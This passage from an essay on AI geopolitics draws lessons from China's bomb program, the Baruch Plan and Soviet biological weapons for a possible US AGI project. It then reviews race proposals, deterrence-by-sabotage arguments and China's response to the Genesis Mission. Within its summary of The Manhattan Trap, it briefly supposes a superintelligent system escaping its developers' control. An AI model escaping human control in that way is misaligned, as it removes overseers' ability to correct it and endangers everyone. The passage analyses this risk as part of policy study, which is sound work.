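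Status also mattered. In 1958 Mao told his generals that, without the bomb, some people would say China counted for nothing. In 1965 the nuclear ministry aimed to test a hydrogen bomb by 1968. Liu Jie explained that this would make China the fastest country to go from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, a record that no military threat required. The Wilson Quarterly's *China Builds the Bomb* lists past humiliation by foreigners among the reasons a very poor country invested so heavily. The test did bring prestige. In an essay published with Zhang's article, Nicola Leveringhaus, a scholar of Chinese nuclear policy, describes congratulations from diplomats in Asia, Africa and Cuba, some of whom spoke of China's bomb as their own.

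People misdate the desire for independence more often than any other explanation for China's nuclear program. One scholar quoted in *The day China entered nuclear age* attributes the 1964 test mainly to Mao's anger at the break with Moscow. That anger may help explain why China continued after 1960, but it cannot explain the 1955 decision, because Moscow was then China's ally and main supplier.

But Mao's reluctance to depend on Soviet protection predated the quarrel, and it is hard to separate from his fear of the United States. Beijing objected to any arrangement in which other governments had nuclear weapons and China did not. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, Zhou called their treaty a huge swindle. He argued that the three governments had already collected the data they needed and were now restricting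 everyone else. If Beijing reasoned the same way about AI, it could see an American pause in frontier development as a trick, especially if Washington asked other countries to pause too.

China built a small nuclear arsenal and did not try to match the superpowers. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) attributes this to poverty more than to principle. Mao saw no point in a beggar competing with a king over treasures, and in 1969 he was still telling the army to prepare for nuclear war. China is no longer poor, so its restraint in the 1960s is a weak reason to expect a modest response to an American AI project.

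### A model for technology policy

Chinese leaders have used the program to justify new ones since at least the 1980s. In March 1986 four senior scientists, including the bomb physicist Wang Ganchang, persuaded Deng Xiaoping to fund a national plan for high technology, which became known as the 863 Program. Two years later, on a visit to a new particle collider, Deng said that China would not count as an important power without its bombs and satellite. In 1999 the government gave medals to 23 of the program's scientists and urged others to follow their example.

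Under this method, called the whole-nation system, the state concentrates people, money and materials on one goal. Xi Jinping has called for a new version of it suited to a market economy, and in April 2025 he applied the phrase to AI.

The comparison with AI has serious problems. The designers of the hydrogen bomb had an exact target, a warhead weighing about a tonne with the force of a million tons of TNT, and a test could show whether it worked. Nobody can specify superintelligence that precisely, so a committee would have trouble deciding which laboratory should get the country's chips or when the work was finished. The bomb also had only one customer, whereas AI companies have millions and learn from them what to build next.

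Zhou's committee could move miners, factories and hospitals because the state owned or controlled all of them, and the uranium was in China. Chinese AI depends on private companies and on chips that foreigners design. Private companies can outdo the state's own projects. Bequelin gives an example from 1984, when a private start-up founded by an engineer from the Academy of Sciences quickly overtook state efforts to make computers handle Chinese characters. Its first customers were government ministries and state-owned companies.

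Chip-making resembles the bomb program more closely than model-building does. It has measurable targets, needs many suppliers to work together, and faces foreign governments that withhold equipment. If Beijing answered an American seizure with the methods of the 1960s, they would probably work better in chip factories than in AI labs.

The story of self-reliance also leaves out how much China learned abroad. Qian Sanqiang trained in Paris, Wang Ganchang spent more than three years at a Soviet-led institute near Moscow, and Qian Xuesen, who headed the missile academy, trained in the United States. Burnham and Fixler (2025) make a similar point about the American bomb in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, tracing it to decades of open science as well as three years of emergency work. They argue that China is now applying that lesson to AI by investing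 in talent and funding research steadily.

Leaders who cite Two Bombs, One Satellite are also picking a program that succeeded. In the 1970s the Chinese state used similar methods to build an airliner, the Y-10. It flew in 1980, but no airline ever put it into service.

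## Two offers of restraint that Moscow distrusted

If a government seized an AI lab to slow the technology down, it would want its rival to believe that it was slowing down. The United States twice tried to convince the Soviet Union of similar restraint. In 1946 it offered to put atomic energy under international control, but it would have kept its own bombs until the end of the process. In 1969 it gave up biological weapons and asked for nothing in return. Moscow went on building the weapon in both cases, and historians still disagree about how much suspicion contributed.

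### An international owner for dangerous work

A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make it for bombs, so an inspector who visits one has to guess what its owners intend. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee on the problem under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with a group of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the consultants decided that inspection alone would not work and proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant with a military use. Countries could keep their power stations and civilian research under licence.

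This would have made the inspectors' job much easier. Only the Authority could have lawfully done dangerous work, so anyone else caught doing it would have been breaking the rules, whatever motive they gave. In Jervis's terms, the plan would have changed the law so that observers could tell attack from defence, which they could not do from the technology alone.

The consultants also proposed that the Authority spread its plants among many countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil, no country would be far ahead.

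### Inspection first, disarmament last

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch first rewrote the proposal to leave most mining and refining to private companies, punish violators swiftly, and prevent any country from using its Security Council veto to escape punishment. He presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a different plan.

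| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Who runs dangerous work** | An international authority | National governments |
| **Early steps** | A survey of uranium and thorium | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| **When the United States gives up its bombs** | After controls and punishments are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| **Who punishes violators** | The United Nations, with no veto | Each country, under its own laws |
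| **Security Council veto** | Abolished for atomic violations | Kept |

Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), gives no date for American disarmament. Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs once governments had agreed on an adequate system of control and put it into effect. A later charter would set the stages. Meanwhile, one of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to find out how much uranium and thorium every country had.

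Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Washington could have learned a great deal about the Soviet program from the survey, then walked out having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, likewise complained that Moscow had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ore, and that the plan asked it to show both before Washington decided whether to stay in the game.

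The survey would also have identified targets for American bombers. Several American generals favoured using force before Moscow got the bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear plants.

Gromyko's plan, like the American one, asked the other side to take the first irreversible step. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, while violators would have answered only to their own countries' courts and Moscow could have vetoed any action by the Security Council.

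Baruch's proposal to abolish the veto made his offer look more threatening to Moscow, and he could have done without it. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that abolishing the veto would gain Washington almost nothing. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious punishment would be war, and a veto could not stop the other powers from fighting. But Moscow had reason to care about the veto, because the United States and its allies had most of the votes at the United Nations. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

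### The Bikini tests

On 1 July 1946, 17 days after Baruch's speech, American forces exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They exploded another underwater on 25 July. A Soviet physicist was among the observers.

The tests broke no promise, because Baruch had never offered to stop work on the bomb during the talks. Moscow objected to the lack of such an offer. In its first detailed attack on the plan, *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process.

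Zaidi and Dafoe mention the tests as an example of infighting within the American government, where the navy and the air force were competing for a role in atomic war. That may well be the right explanation, but it would have been little comfort to an observer in Moscow, who saw the United States talk about giving up the bomb in June and practise using it in July.

### Whether Moscow could have accepted any version

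Soviet diplomats gave some ground. In October 1946 Skobeltsyn warned his superiors that they looked weak because they seemed to oppose any kind of inspection, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 29 October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked the Baruch Plan at the United Nations as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Nine days later he asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international inspection, and Stalin agreed. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto.

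At the end of December, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Moscow could block the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further. *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, adds that Washington refused to give up its bombs without adequate controls because its conventional forces were shrinking fast and Soviet troops seemed to threaten Europe.

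Moscow was at least partly right about the monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had for international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. They say much the same of the Soviet side. But some American moves that looked strategic had personal motives. Baruch rewrote the consultants' plan partly because he refused to be its "messenger boy", and probably also because he wanted to protect private business.

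A gentler version might have had a slightly better chance. In December 1945 the State Department drafted a plan in which one stage did not have to be complete before the next began. Secretary of State James Byrnes took it to Moscow, and Stalin agreed to set up the UN Commission. He gave up little by agreeing, though, so this is weak evidence that he would have accepted inspectors.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any version of the offer would have worked. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have alarmed Stalin, who did not want foreign missions in his country at all. They think agreement would have needed very different circumstances, such as if the two powers had been equally armed or if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945.

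Stalin had also ordered his crash program ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. The first claim suggests that Stalin would have raced whatever Washington did, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The second is also consistent with a Stag Hunt, in which Stalin would have shown restraint if he had trusted the Americans to do the same, but had almost no such trust. He would have acted the same way in either case. An offer in which the Americans disarmed early might have shown which game he was playing, but nobody ever made him one.

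### Nixon's renunciation and the 1972 convention

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons program. This time the Americans went first. They destroyed their stocks in 1971 and 1972, with American and foreign journalists watching, and converted the facilities.

Britain had already proposed a draft treaty on biological weapons alone in July 1969, though they were usually discussed together with chemical weapons. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Moscow opposed the idea at first and changed its mind in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. The remaining text banned developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring the weapons. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April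 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

At the end of 1971, about four months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own biological program. It set up Biopreparat, which looked like part of the civilian biotechnology industry but reported to the military. Including laboratories under three ministries, the program grew to 40 to 50 research and production sites. It lasted until at least 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed.

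The fullest account is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), an 890-page history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. The book draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, Central Committee papers, and declassified British and American documents, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. Nobody outside Russia has seen the records of the original decision, so everything written about the motives behind it is partly guesswork.

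### Evidence that Soviet officials thought it a cover

The KGB, the Soviet security service, had given briefings to every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed. The briefers said that the Americans were still secretly working on biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to work on them too. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) adds that some of the scientists thought this was crude propaganda, but military planners may have believed it.

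The usual story was that Washington had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. This was hard to disprove. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation around a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer research centre. He complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so the building was much as the army had left it, but even a finished cancer laboratory would not have shown him what was happening elsewhere in the country.

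Soviet officers also judged the Americans by Soviet practice. In 1970 an American army journal published a speculative article about a new kind of biological weapon. In the Soviet Union an article like that almost always meant the government approved of the idea, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet readers probably assumed the same of this one.

American intelligence made matters worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After the president announced in November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive biological program, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the program was secretly continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, wrote about the affair in *Polyakov’s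 Run* (2000).

An example with invented numbers shows how much damage such a message could do. Suppose a Soviet analyst starts at even odds that Nixon's renunciation is genuine. The analyst thinks the Americans are four times as likely to destroy their stocks publicly if they have stopped the program as if they are cheating, so the destruction raises the analyst's confidence to 80 percent. Then a trusted agent reports that the program continues, and the analyst considers this report six times as likely if the Americans are cheating as if they have stopped. The odds fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 3, and confidence drops to 40 percent. The earlier reports remained in the files after the deception ended in 1971.

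It is unclear whether the deception changed Soviet policy. The 2012 history suggested that it might have led the Soviets to expand their work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He relied on interviews with former officials and scientists, and noted that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception. The papers are not strong evidence, because they begin some 15 years after the decision. Both claims could be true, since the deception could have enlarged one part of a program that Moscow would have expanded anyway.

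### Evidence that they knew better

The heads of the Soviet intelligence services saw the raw reports, and Zilinskas has no doubt that they knew the Americans had stopped. This is his inference, but later events fit it. Between 1971 and 1992, Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed American program, and the Soviet program continued anyway.

Moscow's acceptance of a treaty without inspectors also suggests that it did not really believe in a hidden American program, since a government that did would have had good reason to want inspectors in American laboratories. But inspectors would have visited Soviet laboratories too, so a government that feared an American program and was also cheating might have made the same choice.

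Secrecy is somewhat better evidence. If Soviet leaders had mainly wanted to deter an American biological attack, they would have gained by letting Washington know they could retaliate in kind. Instead they signed a treaty that made it impossible to admit they had that ability. Zilinskas thinks the military saw an advantage in having weapons that nobody else knew about or had prepared for. He also quotes the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who supposedly told a Politburo meeting in 1971 that the country needed to get along with the capitalists for a while, for their credit and technology, but would keep up its military programs and return to a more aggressive policy by the mid-1980s.

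The best documents date from near the end of the Cold War, when the top Soviet leadership debated how to cover up the program (National Security Archive, 2010). They prove that those leaders knew they were breaking the treaty, but not what Brezhnev's generation believed about the Americans in 1971.

### The people who gained from disbelief

Neither fear nor cunning explains why the expansion came when it did. A better explanation is that two influential men wanted it.

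Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics. Researchers were still catching up after his fall in 1964. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and well-connected biochemist, wanted money for genetic engineering. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new medicines but everything for one new weapon, though Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine. According to a defector's second-hand account, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 that the country needed the new biology for its defence. He could easily argue that the Pentagon was probably already using it.

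General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons program, had some colleagues who thought biological weapons were useless to a country with so many nuclear ones. Nixon had strengthened their case by closing the American program on the grounds that it had little military value. Smirnov therefore had a strong reason to call the closure a trick, and Zilinskas thinks he probably did.

If so, American restraint had begun to work by strengthening the Soviet officials who wanted to stop, until others produced intelligence to counter them. After the seizure of an AI lab, a rival's researchers could similarly undercut officials who favour stopping by insisting that any halt was a pretence.

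The Soviet military also had an enemy in China, with which it had fought border clashes in 1969. Many of the former weapons scientists thought China was the intended target, and nothing Nixon did about American laboratories could have changed the Soviet Union's rivalry with China.

The most senior officials probably knew or could have known that the renunciation was real, while many people below them believed it was a cover. The decision seems to have owed more to Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and a general determination not to fall behind the United States in technology than to any belief about Nixon.

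### Why the restraint was hard to believe

Washington offered to give up too little to show much about its intentions. Under the 1946 offer, it would have kept its bombs and the knowledge of how to make them until the last stage. In 1969 it gave up biological weapons, which it considered nearly useless, and kept its nuclear arsenal. A Soviet official could accept that the biological stocks were gone and still think that American aims had not changed.

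It was also much easier to show that work had stopped in one place than that it had stopped everywhere. A government that halted training runs at a seized AI lab would face the same problem. Foreign visitors could confirm that the machines were off and still suspect that the staff had taken the model weights elsewhere.

In both cases, other parts of the American government undercut the offer. The armed forces tested bombs during the talks on abolishing them, and the FBI and the army told Moscow that Nixon's announcement was false. Neither action seems to have been part of a plan to sabotage the policy, but foreign governments tend to see the separate parts of another government as a single actor.

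The spiral model fits the Baruch talks if Stalin refused mainly because he feared a permanent American monopoly. In that case, a fairer order of steps might have helped, at least a little. If he wanted the bomb for what it would let him do, the deterrence model fits better, and an earlier American concession would only have given him time. Gromyko's recollection perhaps best fits Van Evera's spiral without misperception, since Stalin seems to have understood Truman well enough.

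The spiral model explains the expansion of the Soviet biological weapons program only if Soviet leaders sincerely believed that the United States had a secret program of its own. Americans helped convince some Soviet officials of this, but there is little evidence that the top leaders believed it. If they knew the truth and expanded anyway, the case favours the deterrence model, but only partly. The Soviet program dated from 1928, so Nixon's concession did not create the ambition behind it. Moscow most clearly exploited a treaty that nobody could verify.

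## Proposals for an American AGI project and China's answer to the Genesis Mission

The United States twice failed to convince Moscow that it was holding back. Since 2024, some Americans have proposed that it instead race for AI, through a national project to reach AGI or superintelligence before China does. These proposals come with forecasts of how Beijing would respond. In November 2025 the US government launched the Genesis Mission, a science program that it compared to the Manhattan Project, and Chinese reactions to it partly test those forecasts.

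### From an essay to an official recommendation

The idea reached a wide audience in June 2024 through Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence might arrive before the end of the decade, once AI systems took over AI research, and he expected the US government to start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also expected China's leaders to make an extraordinary effort to compete once they recognised the importance of AGI, by building data centres and power plants faster than the Americans and by stealing American algorithms and model weights. In his account, China would react to the technology whether or not the US government took over the labs, so the government might as well secure them early.

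Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give their supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement. The companies would stay private, so this was a proposal for soft nationalization.

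One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a newsletter article published the same day, found no evidence of this in the 793-page report, which mentioned AGI only where it recommended racing to build it. The article compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, although it had four and the United States had dozens.

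The article also includes a forecast by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who drew on the physicist Steve Hsu's account of meetings with Chinese officials, investors and researchers in 2024. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race, because the people he met assumed that China could copy any American breakthrough within a few years and sell it at a lower price. Gwern expected this attitude to last until the United States demonstrated a working AGI. He predicted that Xi Jinping would then declare an emergency and start racing, much as Stalin ordered a crash atomic bomb program after Hiroshima. Hsu's evidence is two years old and comes from conversations rather than government papers.

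### A project that China would notice

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) contains the most detailed forecast. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including intelligence officers, special forces veterans and researchers at the leading labs. Everyone they asked agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much electricity to hide. Spreading it over several states would not solve the problem, because the links between the sites would be too easy to attack.

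They therefore expect China to know about the project from the start, speed up its own work and disrupt the American work. China makes many of the transformers, generators and other components that American data centres need, and it could delay deliveries while sending the parts to Chinese sites. American managers could mistake the delays for ordinary supply problems.

Harris and Harris weaken their own forecast, though, because they believe that China already spies on every leading American lab and doubt that it could push much harder towards superintelligence than it does now. If they are right, a takeover could not speed China up by much. Part of their evidence is that China announced 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI infrastructure within days of the launch of Stargate, a private American data-centre venture with $100 billion committed. They value the Chinese sum at $275 billion after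 adjusting for lower prices in China, but it is about $137 billion at the market exchange rate they cite. A government can hardly plan spending on that scale in a few days, so the Chinese plan was probably well advanced before the American announcement.

Their proposed project would also be openly hostile to China. Its first task is to actively delay Chinese progress, using some of the most powerful tools of the American security agencies. The second is to secure the labs, and the third is to build controlled superintelligence. Like Aschenbrenner, Harris and Harris want a lead partly for safety, and they add that it could let the United States build no superintelligence at all if the technology seemed uncontrollable. Chinese officials can read this reasoning too, but it would hardly reassure them about the sabotage of their data centres.

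### The Manhattan Trap

Critics of a national project usually dispute that superintelligence is near or that it would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions of people who want to race and argue that racing is a mistake even so. Their argument runs:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. States understand this, and want above all to survive.
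3. A state whose rival is close to superintelligence therefore has a reason to attack before the rival succeeds.
4. An advantage that large would require very fast improvement, which is when developers are most likely to lose control.
5. Even if they kept control, a few people would hold enough power to overthrow their own government.
6. Racing thus endangers the security and freedom that it is meant to protect.

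The first premise requires a sudden jump in military power, because other states could keep up or intervene in time if AI improved gradually. It also requires the new system to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not at anyone's mercy.

The third step matters most for a seizure. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might risk a limited attack even on a nuclear power, using hackers or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. It would weigh the risk of escalation against what it saw as certain and permanent defeat. American advocates have given it reason for fear. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

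Theft would be a safer way for the rival to keep up, which creates a dilemma for the project's managers. The project gains little if spies can steal its results, but keeping them out leaves the rival with only force. Tighter security would be one of the first effects of a seizure, whatever its motive, so a takeover could push a rival from spying towards sabotage.

Katzke and Futerman consider and reject three ways out of this dilemma. The rival might not understand what superintelligence is worth, but then the United States would have no opponent to race. The project might stay secret, but it would need too much power, equipment and staff to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, but only if the race were close, and a close race would leave nobody time to spare for safety.

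Steps 4 and 5 use the first premise to argue against its supporters. A system that could beat every army on earth would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and its developers would have to find ways to control it while it was improving faster than ever. Even if they succeeded, whoever commanded it would have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the country, as well as over China.

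### How much trust restraint would need

Two governments could accept all of this and still race. In an example from the paper, a government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that its rival will build it if it does not. A government that considers these two outcomes equally bad would choose to build superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman think that trust could change this decision. They call the situation a trust dilemma, or Stag Hunt, and give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the values for racing alone and restraint alone, which doesn't fit the argument in the text.) With these values, a state does better to hold back if it sees at least an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. This is why they think inspections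 that are far from perfect could still support an agreement.

The 11 percent figure rests on the generous assumption that holding back alone is only slightly worse than mutual racing. Elsewhere the paper treats being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome for a state. If holding back alone is worth −10, a state must be about 58 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. But the paper also argues that a race could end in war or in a system nobody controls. If mutual racing is therefore worth −8, the threshold falls to 20 percent. The argument for restraint is strong only if leaders believe that a race would be nearly as bad for them as losing one.

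### If Beijing does not share the premises

The trap holds only if a rival accepts both premises. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this, as they aim to criticise the case for racing using its own assumptions. If Chinese leaders doubt that superintelligence would be decisive, they have no reason to risk a war over an American project.

In that case, Katzke and Futerman argue, the United States has no reason to race either, but this seems too quick. An American government might race because it expected China to recognize the importance of AGI later, as Aschenbrenner did, and wanted to be too far ahead to catch by then. It might also want the advantage for its own sake, a motive that Katzke and Futerman exclude by assuming that states seek only security. China's inattention could make racing more attractive to such a government. Seizing a famous company would be a poor way to race, because the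 news might alert China.

Beijing could also think that AI matters enormously but will improve gradually and spread widely. It would then see no sudden jump to prevent, and steady investment would make more sense than an attack or a crash program. Much of the published Chinese comment on American policy fits this intermediate view, though it may not reflect what China's leaders believe about AGI.

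### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a bid for superintelligence to provoke an attack, but they think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

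Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose an AGI Manhattan Project because they expect rival states would try to stop it. A state that saw a rival make a bid for dominance would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, for example by having an insider spoil a training run. It could then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. Every major power can do some of this, so none could expect to finish such a project undisturbed, and none should start one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to agree on the steps of escalation in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

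A serious objection is that a saboteur would find it hard to know when to attack. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable event, but a saboteur has to act before superintelligence exists and judge from outside which training run would go too far. The saboteur risks starting a needless conflict by attacking too early, or achieving nothing by attacking too late. A seizure would be visible, so a worried rival might treat it as the signal to attack. That signal would be unreliable, because a government might also seize a lab to stop its training runs.

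Sabotage may also achieve too little. Bombs destroy chips and buildings, but copies of the weights may survive elsewhere, and so will most of what the researchers know. If an attack delays the project by only a few months, the attacker has to keep attacking, and each attack gives the victim another reason to retaliate. Threats to bomb a nuclear power's data centres are also hard to believe, as Rendall and colleagues pointed out.

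Harris and Harris consider mutual sabotage more likely than open war but warn that the balance could be unstable. They add that sabotage is just as likely if private companies continue to lead. A takeover might reduce the danger a little, because hacking a company is a crime that governments often let pass, while attacking a military facility is closer to an act of war.

### What the Genesis Mission ordered

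President Trump signed the order for the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a race for global technology dominance and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The instructions that follow are much more modest. The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, was to link its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and a set of AI models in one system called the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers would use it to train models on scientific data and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems, 90 days to identify the computers, and 270 days (until 21 August 2026) to try to show the platform working on at least one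 problem.

The order did not take over any company or mention AGI. Companies would join through research agreements, and the department would write rules about who owned the resulting inventions. *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the partners included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, though nobody had defined their roles. CSIS also found that the order relied on existing resources and provided no new money. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) explain in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that an executive order can't create new funding or legal powers, because those have to come from Congress.

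The program also has military purposes. The department later published 26 challenges for Genesis, and Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven that concern nuclear weapons and national security. One would use AI to detect nuclear attacks and another to search decades of weapons-test records. A third is meant to get new warhead designs into production faster.

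### How Chinese commentators read the comparison

Li Yan directs a technology institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. In *America's Genesis Mission*, published two weeks after the order, Li (2025) rejected the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Li argued that the Manhattan Project had a single engineering goal and a war to win, while AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power that keep changing, and that no country can monopolise AI. Li expected a long contest across all of industry and doubted that Washington could sustain its effort, because the administration had cut research funding, the power grid was ageing, and agencies and companies would be reluctant to share their data.

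Li was sure that the order was aimed at China, although it names no country. Li also wrote that the order admitted that American science lagged behind China's. The published text contains no such admission. This may be a slip or a translation error, but it shows how easily even a specialist can read a familiar rivalry into a foreign document.

In the *South China Morning Post* commentary *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, Zhang Zhipeng (2025) noted that the phrase "subject to available appropriations" occurs six times in the order. In the 1940s the government seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents. Under Genesis it has to bargain with companies for data and technology, which Zhang saw as a change from owner to tenant.

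Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai took the comparison more seriously. In *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026) called Genesis a nationwide mobilization on the level of the Apollo and Manhattan projects. In *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power"), Cai and Wang (2026) cite that judgment and treat Genesis as part of Trump's shift toward using AI to expand American power. The two pieces share an author, so they largely represent one opinion.

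Even the alarmed scholars give moderate advice. Cai and Wang want China to keep developing its own technology, take a leading part in global AI governance and work more closely with developing countries, but they do not recommend a crash program.

### The system that China launched in December

On 23 December 2025, 29 days after Trump signed the order, China's national supercomputing network introduced an AI agent for scientists. According to Xinhua's *China Launches Scientific-Computing Agent for Supercomputing Network* (2025), a researcher types a request in ordinary language, and the agent divides the task into steps, schedules computing time, runs the simulation software, analyses the results and writes a report. It could handle nearly 100 common kinds of task, and it cut a day's work to about an hour.

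Xinhua did not mention Genesis. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system*, a reprint from the *South China Morning Post*, presents the agent in its headline as a challenge to Trump's program, but later describes Genesis as Washington's answer to a Chinese policy of August 2025. A reader could therefore conclude that either government started the rivalry.

The network predates the Genesis Mission, so it was not a response to it. In April 2023, China Daily's *Nation to build up supercomputing capacities* reported the science ministry's plan to connect the country's supercomputers by the end of 2025. Construction began that month, and the network opened a year later, according to Xinhua's *China launches national supercomputing network to boost digital economy* (2024).

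Chinese work on AI agents for science was also well under way. CNIC, the computing centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, began internal tests of a similar platform, SciMatrix, a year before Genesis (CNIC, 2026). In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" policy, which put science first among six fields for AI. By then the academy had released a scientific model connected to 170 million papers and more than 300 computing tools, according to a news item in the Chinese science journal 科技导报 (*AI+科学技术让发现提速、转化提效、方法可证*, 2025).

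| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | China starts building the supercomputing network |
| April 2024 | The network opens |
| November 2024 | Internal tests of SciMatrix begin |
| August 2025 | The "AI+" policy puts science first |
| **24 November 2025** | **Trump launches the Genesis Mission** |
| 23 December 2025 | The network launches its AI agent |
| Early 2026 | A new core site in Zhengzhou begins trial operation |
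| April 2026 | China launches a 60,000-chip cluster for AI in science |

It is less clear when work on the agent itself began, because none of these accounts gives a date. A good team could put a simple agent on top of an existing network in a month, but this one came with more than 120 specialised collections of knowledge, which would normally take longer to assemble and test. Its developers had therefore almost certainly done most of the work before Trump signed the Genesis Mission order.

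The 2023 plan had a deadline at the end of 2025, which is enough to explain a launch in the last week of that year. Officials could still have chosen the date or the publicity with Genesis in mind.

The Chinese program grew quickly afterwards. In *国产算力,撑起AI产业脊梁*, a Chinese newspaper report on the Zhengzhou site, Yang quotes an engineer who put the site's capacity at a fifth to a quarter of all the computing power China had in 2025. Henan Provincial Government's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) adds that the cluster runs on Chinese-designed chips and that the national government had made very large clusters a priority for the year. In July the network invited outside developers to contribute their own agents, according to Yicai Global (2026). Genesis may have helped officials argue for some of this spending, but all of it fits plans China made before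 November 2025, so the 60,000 chips do not show that Genesis set off a crash program.

### What a public program can show about a secret takeover

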